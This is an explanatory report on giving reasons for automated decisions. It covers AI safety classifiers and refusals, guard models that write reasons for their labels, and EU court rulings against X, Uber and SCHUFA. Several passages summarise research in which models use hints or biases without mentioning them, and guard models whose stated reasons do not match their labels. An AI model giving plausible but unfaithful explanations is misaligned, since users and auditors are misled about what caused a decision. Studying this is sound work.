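Anthropic does explain the usual cause of one category of refusal, `reasoning_extraction`, and how to fix it. These refusals usually come from an instruction to write out the model's private reasoning, and the documentation lists common forms, such as a field named "reasoning" in a template. The instruction can be in a tool's description or in the developer's standing instructions, where the end user can't see it. Anthropic tells developers to change the prompt to ask for a short explanation of the answer instead. Developers can then test whether the change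 works.

Of the three meanings of "why", the notice, the label and the API fields mostly cover what happened. They show which model declined, which one answered and, usually, the policy area. The category also partly explains the cause, since it shows which policy area triggered the classifier, but not the words, score or threshold behind the result. A security teacher who sees `cyber` still doesn't know whether the trigger was an example in the lesson, a file or the whole conversation.

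Anthropic justifies the rule by saying that its models could help people carry out serious cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That is a reasonable defence of a broad classifier, but it isn't evidence that the classifier was right about this teacher's lesson.

The remedies are also mostly general. Users can report a mistaken block through "Send feedback", which Anthropic uses to improve the classifiers. Anthropic doesn't promise in its help article to decide individual cases, so reporting a block isn't equivalent to an appeal. If a reasoning refusal persists after rewording, developers can contact support with the request's ID, which at least lets staff find the record.

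Professionals can apply for adjusted safeguards through Anthropic's verification programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences. Approval changes which rules apply to their future requests, but doesn't settle whether an earlier fallback was a mistake. The instructions can also be confusing. The help article for Opus 5.5 says the model isn't available through the cybersecurity programme, while the Fable 5.2 page invites security teams to apply for it there. The help article is probably out of date, but a teacher who read only that article would give up unnecessarily.

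Anthropic also has more specific explanations for some conversations than its documented API responses give customers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks Claude to assess a conversation after each of its responses. Claude records whether the request was potentially harmful, the type of harm, a priority for human review, whether it refused, and one sentence explaining what led to the assessment. The documented response fields don't include that sentence. The security teacher could learn more from it than from `cyber`, provided that it accurately described what had raised the concern.

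## Guard models that write their own reasons: are the reasons true, and do they help?

Claude's sentence about what raised a concern would help the security teacher only if it were true. The same applies to the reasons that guard models, which are language models trained to check content, write for their labels. On 29 October 2025, OpenAI released two guard models that write such reasons and that anyone can download and run, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

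### From a score to a written reason

To build an ordinary classifier, a company labels thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under its policy and trains a model to reproduce the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that the classifier never receives the policy itself. It learns the boundary between safe and unsafe content from the examples, so the company has to retrain it when the policy changes.

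gpt-oss-safeguard receives the policy along with every piece of content. Suppose a gaming forum bans posts that explain how to cheat but exempts bug reports (the forum and its posts are invented). A player writes: "If you jump while reloading, you can walk through the north wall. Please fix this." The forum's software sends the policy and the post to the model. The model first writes out how the policy applies, in a text called a chain of thought, and then returns a label. It might write that the post gives instructions for walking through a wall, and label it a violation. If the forum rewords the policy, the model applies the new wording to the next post without any retraining.

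An ordinary classifier might have returned only a score of 0.81. The player can dispute the written reason by replying that the post was a bug report, and an auditor can test its claim.

The public weights may be even more useful to the auditor, because anyone who has the policy, the post and the settings can rerun the check on their own computers. Outsiders can't do this with GOV.UK Chat's private prompts or Anthropic's classifiers. OpenAI has also published ready-made policies for the model, introduced in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). If a developer uses one of these unchanged, the policy is public too.

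### How often the model finds the right rule

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports the company's own test, in which a model received several policies at once and an input counted as correct only if the model's label was right under all of them. The 120b model was correct on 46.3% of inputs, the 20b model on 43.6%, and gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI's larger general model, on 43.2%. On ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot queries, the two guard models had F1 scores of 79.3% and 79.9%. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations caught.) OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power.

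A guard model can also return the right label and cite the wrong rule. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 AI-written conversations. Models had to list every rule that a conversation broke, about six on average. The guard model gpt-oss-safeguard-120b found the exact set in 38.6% of cases when the rules were independent of each other, 2.0% when the policy included exceptions and conditions, and 0.2% when the policy used invented concepts. GPT-5.5, a much stronger general model, found the exact set in 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9% of cases.

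The results suggest that guard models get clauses like the exemption for bug reports wrong, although one missed rule counts as a failure here and these policies are much longer than the forum's. Asking about one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already gathered, raised the score on policies with exceptions from 2.0% to 42.3%. Those policies averaged about 29 rules, so this would take about 29 calls per conversation. A short policy would need a manageable number of calls, and the auditor would get a separate answer for each rule.

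### Saving time on reasons

Several newer guard models write fewer reasons to run faster. *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents one from the bank Capital One that can explain every label, none, or only those it predicts to be difficult. Without reasons, one version had an average F1 score of 89.3% and took an average of 2.6 seconds per response. With reasons for every label, it scored 89.7% and took 11.6 seconds. With reasons only for labels predicted to be difficult, it scored 90.3% and took 7.5 seconds. Written reasons therefore made little difference to overall accuracy. In the selective setting, a user whose case is predicted to be easy gets no reason.

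Auditors could borrow a comparison from the training method. Kazemi Rad and colleagues ask the model for a label both with and without reasoning about the policy. They reward it most when the reasoning corrects a wrong label, and penalise it most when the reasoning makes a right label wrong. If the two labels match, writing the reason didn't change the label, although the reason may still describe what determined it.

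They also tested a model listed as "SafeGuard-20b", apparently OpenAI's smaller guard model, at three levels of reasoning effort. Its average F1 score fell from 90.5% at low effort to 82.0% at high effort, while the time per example rose from 8 to 63 seconds. A log should therefore include the effort setting, because a replay at another level could easily produce a different label.

Other designs separate the explanation from the decision. The guard model in *RealGuard* (2026) reasons in internal numerical states that people can't read, and a separately trained component writes an explanation if someone requests one. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a similar model, LR-Guard. Its developers compared the reconstructed reasoning with the text of the model it learned from and found semantic similarity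 of 0.83 to 0.89. But resemblance to another model's reasoning doesn't show what produced LR-Guard's label. *RealGuard* warns that an explanation can be useful for review without being a true account of what caused the decision, and that a fluent explanation can support an incorrect decision.

### Plausible reasons and faithful ones

Researchers call an explanation plausible if it seems reasonable to a reader, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) credits the distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests faithfulness by whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. If the forum's model flagged the post because the post gave instructions, the player should be able to predict that a version without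 them will pass.

OpenAI doesn't promise this. It did not directly train the chains of thought to look any particular way, and warns that they can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model is supposed to interpret. Its model card, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, advises against showing them to general users, so the player would probably get a shortened or rewritten version, and the rewriting could introduce new errors.

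There is little direct evidence on whether guard models' reasons are faithful. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) observes that developers of guard models that reason in text generally haven't analysed whether that reasoning is faithful.

Auditors can most easily check whether a guard model's label follows from its written reasoning. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, found guard models that identified a harm in their reasoning and then returned "safe", and others that reasoned towards "safe" and returned "unsafe". *TRACE* (2026) gives an example that an auditor who checked only the labels would miss. A guard model called Octopus correctly labelled a prompt, a reasoning trace and a final response as unsafe, but its explanations failed to identify the unsafe passages.

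Finding influences that a model's stated reason leaves out requires an experiment. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic gave models questions with hints to the answer, and the models often used the hints without mentioning them. If a hint changes a model's answer, a reason that omits the hint is incomplete, even if it sounds sensible.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran a similar experiment with six models acting as judges. Each judge compared 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of creative texts, picking the better response in each pair and giving a short reason. The researchers added false labels to the responses, such as dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025, and then swapped the labels.

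When GPT-4o judged factual answers, swapping the dates changed how often it chose the first answer by 30 percentage points, but its reasons never mentioned the dates. When Claude 3 Haiku judged creative writing, the change was 71 points, and its reasons never mentioned the dates either. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned the dates in 46% and 57% of their reasons on factual answers, but the swap still changed their choices by 37 and 32 points. Such mentions would help an auditor find the bias.

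These six models are fairly old, and choosing between two answers differs from applying a policy. Models that reason at length may also be more faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, though that study used only one type of hint.

### Changing what the reason cites

The forum can test the reason in the player's own case:

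1. Run the original post several times to see whether the label is stable.
2. Remove the instructions about jumping and reloading. The label should change to "allowed".
3. Put the instructions back and change something the reason doesn't mention, such as the player's username. The label should stay the same.
4. Restore the original post and remove the cheating rule from the policy. The label should change to "allowed".

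The guard model in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) highlights the words that supposedly made a prompt unsafe, which makes the second step easy to automate. When its developers hid the one, two or three highest-scoring words, its classifications got worse with each additional word hidden. This suggests that the classifier did rely on those words. Hiding the same number of other words would show how much of the decline came from damaging the text.

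*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) included that kind of control. Open models chose between short profiles, of films for example, and often rejected one on the grounds that it lacked a fact such as the director's date of death. Rastogi added a sentence with the missing fact and asked again, then repeated the test with an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead.

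In the first group of three models, when only one of the two sentences made a model switch to the rejected profile, it was the relevant sentence about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant one. So the stated reasons seem to have had some influence, but the effect was not statistically significant for three other models, or for the original three with more options. The irrelevant sentence also had more effect when Rastogi added it to the rejected profile than to one the model hadn't mentioned. Without the irrelevant sentence as a control, a tester could easily mistake the effect of any edit for the effect of supplying the missing fact.

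About 32% of the model's specific complaints were false because the profile contained the fact described as missing. The forum should therefore check whether the post contains what the reason cites before running any experiment.

The fourth step has produced the clearest results for a guard model. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took conversations that broke a policy and removed only the broken rules from the policy, so that the correct label became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, switched to "safe" in 64% of cases without written reasoning and 82% with it. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers trained to apply custom policies, did so in only 36%.

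If DynaGuard still flags a conversation that no remaining rule forbids, something other than the policy must be enough to produce the label. An explanation that cites the removed rule would then be plausible but misleading. Reordering the rules also reduced DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%, although the order did not affect the correct answer. Qwen's results are more encouraging because they suggest that writing out the reasoning can make the label depend more on the policy.

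An unchanged label doesn't always mean that the reason was false. If the player's post also insulted a moderator, removing the instructions would still leave a violation. The forum would have to remove both the instructions and the insult to see the label change, as with the bank's two blocking rules.

### When the stage's reason is not the verdict's reason

Even a perfectly faithful reason explains only the output of one stage. OpenAI leaves developers to decide how, if at all, to use the label. Suppose the forum suspends players after three violations, and this post is the third. The guard model can explain why it flagged the post, but the suspension also depended on two earlier posts that were not in its input. If the player wins an appeal against one of those, the suspension should end even though the latest label was correct.

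OpenAI's pipeline has a similar gap. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers first select the relevant content, and an internal model called Safety Reasoner then reviews it. Its reasoning can explain how it categorised a question about viruses, but not why the classifier sent that question for review and let a similar one through. Safety Reasoner sometimes runs while the user is already getting an answer, and OpenAI can intervene if the model finds a problem. In those cases the log needs to record the time of each step, or it may look as though the review came before the answer.

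The software that extracts the label from the model's text can also make mistakes. In 17.1% of the responses that could be checked in Rastogi's experiment, an early version of the extraction rule returned the option that the model had just rejected. A forum's software could similarly turn "this does not break the cheating rule" into a violation, and the player would lose the post even though the model's reasoning was correct. The forum should therefore store the model's full text as well as the extracted label.

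### Do reasons help the people who receive them?

Most experiments on refusals measure how people feel about them. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people read requests with an assigned motive, harmless or malicious, and each rated eight prepared responses on seven-point scales. A bare refusal got the worst reactions. Explaining the refusal helped, particularly with perceived transparency, but people reacted better still to a vague answer that gave general information without disclosing that anything was withheld. On every positive measure, the vague answer lowered ratings less than half as much as a bare refusal did.

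Those measures included transparency, which means participants rated a response that concealed its refusal as more transparent than one that stated it. A company that designed refusals to maximise such ratings would end up with something like Claude Fable 5's original hidden safeguard.

Explanations do less to raise people's satisfaction with refusals when refusals are frequent. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions each, some with correct answers and some with false ones. Most participants also saw two or four refusals. With two refusals, adding an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. People were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers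 less accurate than the correct ones.

These refusals concerned missing knowledge, so people might react differently to safety refusals. The explanations were also scripted: the researchers rotated two stock reasons, insufficient information and conflicting information, across the questions. Neither reason was based on anything a model had found, but satisfaction still rose. A company therefore can't use customer satisfaction as evidence that its explanations are true.

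Research on social media has looked at behaviour as well as opinions. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) cites a 2019 study of explanations for removed posts, by Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, as evidence that explanations can encourage people to keep participating. According to the review, it is unclear whether those people have accepted the rules or learned to get around them. The review also reports that simply directing users to general guidelines reduces perceived fairness. *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media* (Cai, Patel and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which explanations increased perceived fairness, and its own experiment also concerned perceptions.

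Users who behave better after receiving an explanation may be responding to the removal of their post rather than to the explanation. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) found that removing a comment on ChangeMyView, an online debating community, in itself reduced its author's later rule-breaking. To measure what an explanation adds, researchers need to compare users whose posts were removed with an explanation to users whose posts were removed without one.

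Neither satisfaction nor perceived fairness shows whether people understood the verdict. To test understanding, researchers could show the player the reason and several edited versions of the post, and ask which ones the guard model would allow. If the reason helps, the player should predict better with it than without it. Zheng's and Nahar's teams didn't ask participants to make such predictions, and didn't let them appeal.

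A separate experiment is needed to test whether reasons help people contest verdicts. Researchers could take verdicts that experts have judged right or wrong and randomly give participants no reason, the guard model's own reason, or a reason that has passed the tests above. They would then count how many wrong verdicts participants got reversed and how much time they spent appealing correct ones. A persuasive but false reason could well do worse than none, because it might convince people with a good case to give up.

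Until someone runs that experiment, the forum can tell the player, "Our automated check flagged the first sentence as instructions for cheating." This is accurate if the model wrote that reason and its label led to the removal. The forum should say "We removed your post because it gave instructions for cheating" only after testing the reason, because that makes a stronger claim. Either message should mention the exemption for bug reports, since that is the argument the player needs.

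## Dutch courts order X and Uber to give reasons

The gaming forum could decide how much to tell the player, but in the European Union the law limits an operator's choice. Two disputes before the Amsterdam courts led to unusually detailed rulings on what people can demand after software has flagged them. One was over a hidden restriction on the social network X, and the other was over drivers locked out of Uber's app. In both cases, getting an answer took a long time.

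### Which laws require a reason

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

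Article 15(1)(h) requires a company, on request, to disclose that it makes decisions of this kind and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the expected consequences. In a credit-scoring case in February 2025, the EU Court of Justice interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the particular decision.

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a hosting service, meaning one that stores content its users supply, to send a statement of reasons when it restricts content or an account because it considers the content illegal or against its terms. The user doesn't have to request the statement, and the duty applies whether software or a person made the decision. The forum would therefore owe the player a statement. Article 17 doesn't obviously cover a chatbot's refusal, because the chatbot withholds an answer rather than hiding something the user posted.

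### The restriction on Danny Mekić's account

On 11 October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur and PhD student with a paid X account, shared a news article about criticism of an EU plan to scan private messages for child abuse material. His post contained the Dutch word "kinderporno". X's detection system, which selected posts by certain words, flagged the post, and the software then restricted his whole account. His posts disappeared from search results and from the timelines of people who didn't follow him, and X stopped suggesting his name when someone started typing it.

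X didn't tell him about the restriction, and he learned of it from other users two days later. On 16 October X lifted it, again without telling him, after a further review found it unjustified. The rulings don't record whether a person carried out that review.

X answered Mekić's emails with a standard reply that a specialist "may get back to you in select cases". It later sent a second email that described its automated checks in general terms. DSA Observatory's *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (2024) points out that this email neither confirmed nor denied that X had restricted his account. X did not identify the post until January 2024, after Mekić had gone to court.

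The second email also mentioned safeguards to avoid catching journalists and researchers. This sounds like an exception in the combination rule, similar to the one for verified devices in the bank's pipeline. Mekić researched automated decisions, and X itself described him to the court as a journalist, so the exception seems to have been meant for people like him. Neither ruling explains why the exception failed.

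Mekić brought two cases. On 4 July 2024, the Amsterdam district court ruled on his rights under the GDPR (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024). The next day, a small-claims judge of the same court ruled on his case under the DSA (Court of Amsterdam, 2024, available in English).

### What a statement of reasons must contain

In the DSA case, X argued that Article 17 didn't apply because it had restricted an account, not a specific piece of content. The judge replied that hiding the whole account also hides each post in it. X also argued that its messages to Mekić had satisfied Article 17. The judge disregarded the November email because X couldn't prove that Mekić had received it, and added that it was far too general.

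The table sets the required contents against what X had disclosed by January 2024, and against what a pipeline with several stages could supply.

| Required contents | What X had disclosed | What a pipeline could supply |
|---|---|---|
| The measure and, where relevant, its territory and duration | A temporary restriction on the account, without its extent or exact end date | The measure, from the verdict. The duration may depend on a later review |
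| The facts behind the decision, and whether it followed a report or the company's own investigation | The post, and that nobody had reported it | The post and the match, if the log connects them to the account restriction |
| Any use of automation, including to detect the content | That X scans posts automatically | Which stages were software, if the log records this |
| The law or contract term relied on, and why the content breaches it | A general reference to measures against child sexual exploitation | The rule attached to the filter, but often not why this content breaches it |
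| How to complain to the company, use an out-of-court body or go to court | Nothing | Standard text |

Article 17 also requires the statement to be clear and as specific as reasonably possible, so that the person can use those remedies. A company could automate most of the statement. X's omission of the last item is the hardest to excuse, because X could send every user the same paragraph.

The breach is harder to explain. X's filter matched a word and treated the post as possibly associated with child abuse. It never established that the post broke a rule, and the later review found that it didn't. On 11 October, X could truthfully have said something like: "Our software restricted your account because your post contained a word that we associate with child abuse material. Nobody has checked the post yet." This gives the cause and lets Mekić respond, but it doesn't identify a breach of X's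 terms.

X argued that individual notices were disproportionate because it had so many posts. The judge noted that the DSA places extra transparency duties on the largest platforms, and expected more effort from X because of its size.

The judge also found the restriction itself unjustified. X has good reason to act against child abuse material, but Mekić's post wasn't that, so X had no valid ground for withholding part of a service he had paid for, even though its detection system had flagged the post. X's terms allowed it to suspend paid services at any time and for any reason, but X couldn't rely on them because the judge found them unfair to consumers. A company that deliberately sets a filter to catch too much may therefore have to answer for each false positive, at least to paying customers, even if the filter worked as intended.

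Mekić gained surprisingly little from the judge's finding that X had breached Article 17. The judge refused to declare the breach formally or to order a proper statement of reasons, because Mekić now knew why X had restricted him and had evidently been able to go to court. The formal declaration covers only breach of contract, although Golunova (2024), in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*, says the court declared violations of the DSA. X had to pay Mekić $1.87, the part of his subscription that he had claimed. It also had to give him a working point of contact or pay €100 a day, up to €100,000.

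On this reasoning, a company can ignore Article 17 until a user sues, then avoid an order to explain by giving its reasons through its lawyers. The judge's approach makes sense for one applicant who already has the facts, but it gives a platform little reason to notify the many users who will never sue.

### The request for X's internal log

Mekić's GDPR case went further because he asked for the records themselves. X had mostly referred him to its privacy policy. Rechtbank Amsterdam compared this response to a picture puzzle in which he had to search for information about himself.

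One of X's three defences was that the decision wasn't automated because people had set the detection system's parameters. The court rejected this because no person had taken part in the decision to restrict Mekić's account. If setting the parameters were enough, hardly any decision by software would count as automated.

X also relied on trade secrets, but barely supported the claim and didn't connect it to particular data. The court noted that Mekić had never asked for the algorithm and had no right to it. Finally, X pointed out that Mekić might write articles about its systems. The court replied that people don't have to give a reason for requesting their data, and that it was up to X to prove abuse.

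For Article 22 to apply, the restriction also had to affect Mekić significantly. The court found that it could, partly because he used the account professionally and partly because X might have reported him to NCMEC, an American organisation that combats child abuse, which could have got him barred from the United States. But the court refused his request for records of such a report, because X denied making one and he had no real evidence of one. The finding therefore rests partly on a report that X apparently never made. The effect on his work might have been enough, but the ruling leaves companies unsure how serious a restriction has to be.

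The court ordered X to explain the automated decision, including the factors it had taken into account, in enough detail for Mekić to understand the reasons and challenge them. It also held that such information should avoid words like "may" and "possibly". X wrote in its November email that posts "may be associated" with abuse and that it "may restrict" them, so Mekić could not have worked out from the email whether any of this had happened to him.

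X also had to provide information on reputation scores and labels, and on his entries in Guano, its internal log of actions taken on an account. The court refused his request for information about blacklists because he hadn't shown that he was on one. X had a month to comply, after which it would owe €4,000 for each day it failed to do so.

In August 2024 X offered Mekić some of the data if he signed a non-disclosure agreement, and he refused. According to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions*, X then asked the court to cancel or reduce the penalties, arguing that it had done everything possible. In March 2025 the court ruled that X could have complied but chose not to. It also rejected Mekić's request for higher penalties, because he had told X he wouldn't collect the existing ones for the time being.

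X eventually released the Guano notes with large parts blacked out and argued on appeal that the full notes would reveal how its moderation, spam filters and advertising system worked. In an unpaid expert opinion for the case, *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen*, Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš (2025) countered that the notes contain the results of X's moderation logic, not the logic itself, so one user's notes would be of little use to a competitor or to someone trying to evade the filters. They also pointed out that the DSA already obliges X to disclose much of the same information.

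The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the unredacted notes section by section and rejected most of X's claims in April 2026, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). X couldn't show why telling this user that it had labelled his content unsuitable for work would help anyone get around its systems. The advertising labels only reflected a level of reliability, and some of the spam labels were out of date.

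The judges allowed X to withhold the names of employees and the exact times of automated actions. They accepted that the times could show bot operators how quickly X's systems respond, and considered the date sufficient for Mekić. Giving only the date is a sensible compromise for most users, but an auditor would still need the times when several stages act on the same day. The date alone doesn't reveal their order, which can determine which stage caused the restriction, as it did in the bank's pipeline.

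The judges' method, in which someone independent read everything and the company had to defend each deletion, could also work for other pipelines. Earlier cases left a choice between giving the user details that might help an attacker and telling them almost nothing. The method is slow, though. According to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026), Mekić had received only about 10% of his data by the time of the ruling, two and a half years after a five-day restriction.

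### Uber's two reviewers

X's software had restricted Mekić without human approval. Uber, by contrast, maintained that its staff had made the decisions about its drivers.

Uber's software looked for signs of fraud in drivers' activity. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, two employees on a risk team then assessed the flagged cases under internal protocols. If they concluded that a driver had committed fraud, Uber deactivated the account and the driver lost the income from it. The drivers received a message saying they had broken their contract by committing fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the appeal ruling, notes that Uber had no personal contact with them.

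The message gave "fraud" as the reason, which a driver could hardly answer. The word could refer to cancelled trips, a shared account or manipulated location data, and each would call for different evidence. Several drivers asked Uber for their data and for an explanation of the automated decision. Uber replied that the decisions weren't solely automated, because specially trained people had reviewed the accounts, and that Article 15(1)(h) therefore didn't require it to explain the logic.

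The district court had accepted this in 2021, but the Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. It found too little evidence that the employees' involvement was "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in the AI Incident Database). The employees worked in Kraków, Uber hadn't made their qualifications clear, and the drivers had been given no chance to tell their side.

The Court of Appeal also rejected Uber's trade secrets argument. Article 15(4) of the GDPR lets a company limit a copy of someone's data to protect the rights of others. According to Irion and colleagues, the court held that this limit doesn't apply to the right to an explanation, and that Uber's interests were sufficiently protected as long as it didn't have to hand over the algorithm itself. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, considers the ruling and two others issued that day highly significant for the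 much-debated right to an explanation, because the court granted most of the drivers' requests.

Uber still didn't comply fully, and in October 2023 the district court held that it owed €584,000 in penalties. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023), the case concerned two drivers and the sum would grow by €4,000 a day. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, called Uber's refusal "highly objectionable" in a statement published by their union, ADCU. A large company may prefer to pay a daily penalty of this size rather than disclose how it detects fraud.

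### When a person's review counts

Together, the rulings give a fairly practical test for human intervention. In Mekić's case, the court held that it requires a person who assesses the restriction, has the authority to change it and considers all the relevant data. Under the Uber ruling, the company must also be able to prove this. A court will want evidence that employees actually reviewed the case, beyond a protocol telling them to do so.

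X's further review corrected the mistake, but only after the restriction had been in force for five days. Even if a person carried out that review, they had no part in the original decision. A company that restricts first and reviews later is therefore still making a solely automated decision, and it should explain that decision when it takes effect if the effect is significant.

For an auditor, the human reviewer is another stage of the pipeline, and often the worst documented one. A useful record would include the reviewer's role and training, what was on their screen, any reply from the driver, the options the reviewer had and the reason they gave. If the record says only "fraud confirmed", nobody can tell whether the reviewer examined the trips or just accepted the software's flag.

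Statistics can help but need careful interpretation. Suppose reviewers confirm 990 of 1,000 flags. The software may be very accurate, or the reviewers may simply defer to it. Uber could find out which by mixing in some flagged accounts that it already knows to be innocent. If reviewers confirm those too, their agreement is weak evidence that the other flags are correct. A court would learn far more from this test than from a job description.

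The burden of proof matters because the user can't see the review. A customer of the Dutch online bank bunq assumed that software had triggered an investigation into them and asked the bank to explain the software's logic. The bank replied that it had made no automated decision, and a court in The Hague sided with it, according to A&O Shearman. The bank may well have been right, but customers can rarely offer more than an assumption, so their right to an explanation depends heavily on how much evidence the judge demands from the company.

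Article 22 also gives companies an incentive to add a reviewer who approves everything, since adding a reviewer can remove the duty to explain an automated decision and that kind of reviewer costs the least. Article 17 of the DSA doesn't have this weakness, because a platform owes the user a statement of reasons whether a person or a system made the decision. But Article 17 wouldn't have helped Uber's drivers much, since Uber deactivated them over their conduct on trips and not over content they had posted.

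### Millions of statements in one database

Online platforms must also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. *The DSA's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) compared 353 million entries that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days with the platforms' own transparency reports. It found many inconsistencies, and X's data had the most. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) studied 131 million statements from November 2023 and concluded that the form left platforms a lot of discretion over how specific to be. Both studies cover the database's first months, so they don't show how platforms report now.

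The form has one field for whether software detected the content and another for whether the decision was fully, partly or not at all automated. Mekić's restriction would count as automatically detected and fully automated. If Uber's deactivations belonged in the database, they would presumably count as partly automated, however long the reviewers had spent on each case. The fields also don't distinguish a word filter from a pipeline of five classifiers, or show which stage produced the decision.

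Researchers can use the entries to compare how often platforms declare automation and which grounds they cite. They can't calculate the false positive rate, because the entries don't include the removed posts. They also can't tell whether the user received the same explanation, or any at all. Mekić's case came to light because he asked, which is why Irion and colleagues describe the right of access as a complement to Article 17, because it lets a user check whether the platform did what it should have done without being asked.

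### Who enforces the duty to give reasons

Public authorities have done less about missing notices than the number of statements might suggest. Five days after X restricted him, Mekić asked the Dutch consumer and market regulator, the ACM, to act against the company. The ACM refused in March 2024 in its *Afwijzing handhavingsverzoek* (2024). The Dutch state secretary for justice, van Bruggen, later told parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak* (2026) that the ACM sets its own priorities and may consider its help less necessary if a civil court is already dealing with the dispute. A user who sues can therefore weaken the case for a public investigation that might help everyone else X has restricted.

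Van Bruggen also told parliament in June 2026 that the Court of Appeal's ruling took immediate effect but it was up to the parties to enforce it. Members of parliament had asked whether the government would seek to make the ruling the standard across the EU. Van Bruggen saw no need, because in the government's view the ruling applied existing law to one set of facts and didn't reinterpret that law.

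In October 2025 the European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram didn't let users add explanations or evidence when they appealed moderation decisions. That would make even a perfect statement of reasons less useful, because a user in Mekić's position could learn that a word had triggered the filter but couldn't explain that he was quoting the news. The Commission's €120 million fine against X in December 2025 concerned other duties under the DSA, including its advertising archive and researchers' access to data.

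Courts remain the more direct route. A court in Ghent found that Meta had failed to inform a restricted user about the existence, logic and consequences of its automated decision-making, according to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*. In March 2026 the Gerechtshof Amsterdam (2026), the same Court of Appeal, backed a DSA claim against Meta with penalties, but that claim concerned users' choice of feed, not notices.

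That month the EU Court of Justice also gave companies a new argument against some access requests, in a case about a man who subscribed to a German optician's newsletter and then requested his data. Goodwin's *Weaponising Access Rights* (2026) explains that a company may refuse even a first request as excessive if it is part of a deliberate attempt to create a compensation claim. Mekić's request was different because X had restricted his account before he asked for anything. But a user who suspects a hidden restriction often has no proof until the company answers, so they would be wise to state in the request what they noticed and when.

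## Banks and insurers: reasons for a refusal, and laws that forbid giving them

X and Uber each held all the evidence about their own decisions, but a lender often doesn't, because it buys a credit score from one firm and a fraud check from another. Each firm can then tell the customer to ask someone else. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) has dealt with this problem in two cases, one about a loan and one about a phone contract.

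### When a score counts as the decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business customers made the actual decisions.

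In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU rejected that last argument. If only the lender's refusal counted as an automated decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't explain it because it generally doesn't have the information. The court therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

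SCHUFA's legal duties therefore depend on how other companies use its scores. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* notes that the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in the refusal. The same score could be a decision if a bank refuses everyone below 50, but only information if a bank considers it alongside an interview, and SCHUFA may not know how each bank uses it.

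The percentage of low-scoring applicants a bank refuses can lead an auditor to overestimate how much the score matters. Suppose 1,000 applicants score below 50 and the bank refuses 930 of them, or 93%. If 900 of the 1,000 also broke a policy rule that always leads to refusal, the auditor learns more about the score from the other 100, of whom the bank refused only 30.

### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

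In the Austrian case, a mobile phone operator refused a woman identified as CK a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency gave her information showing that her credit standing was very good and told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

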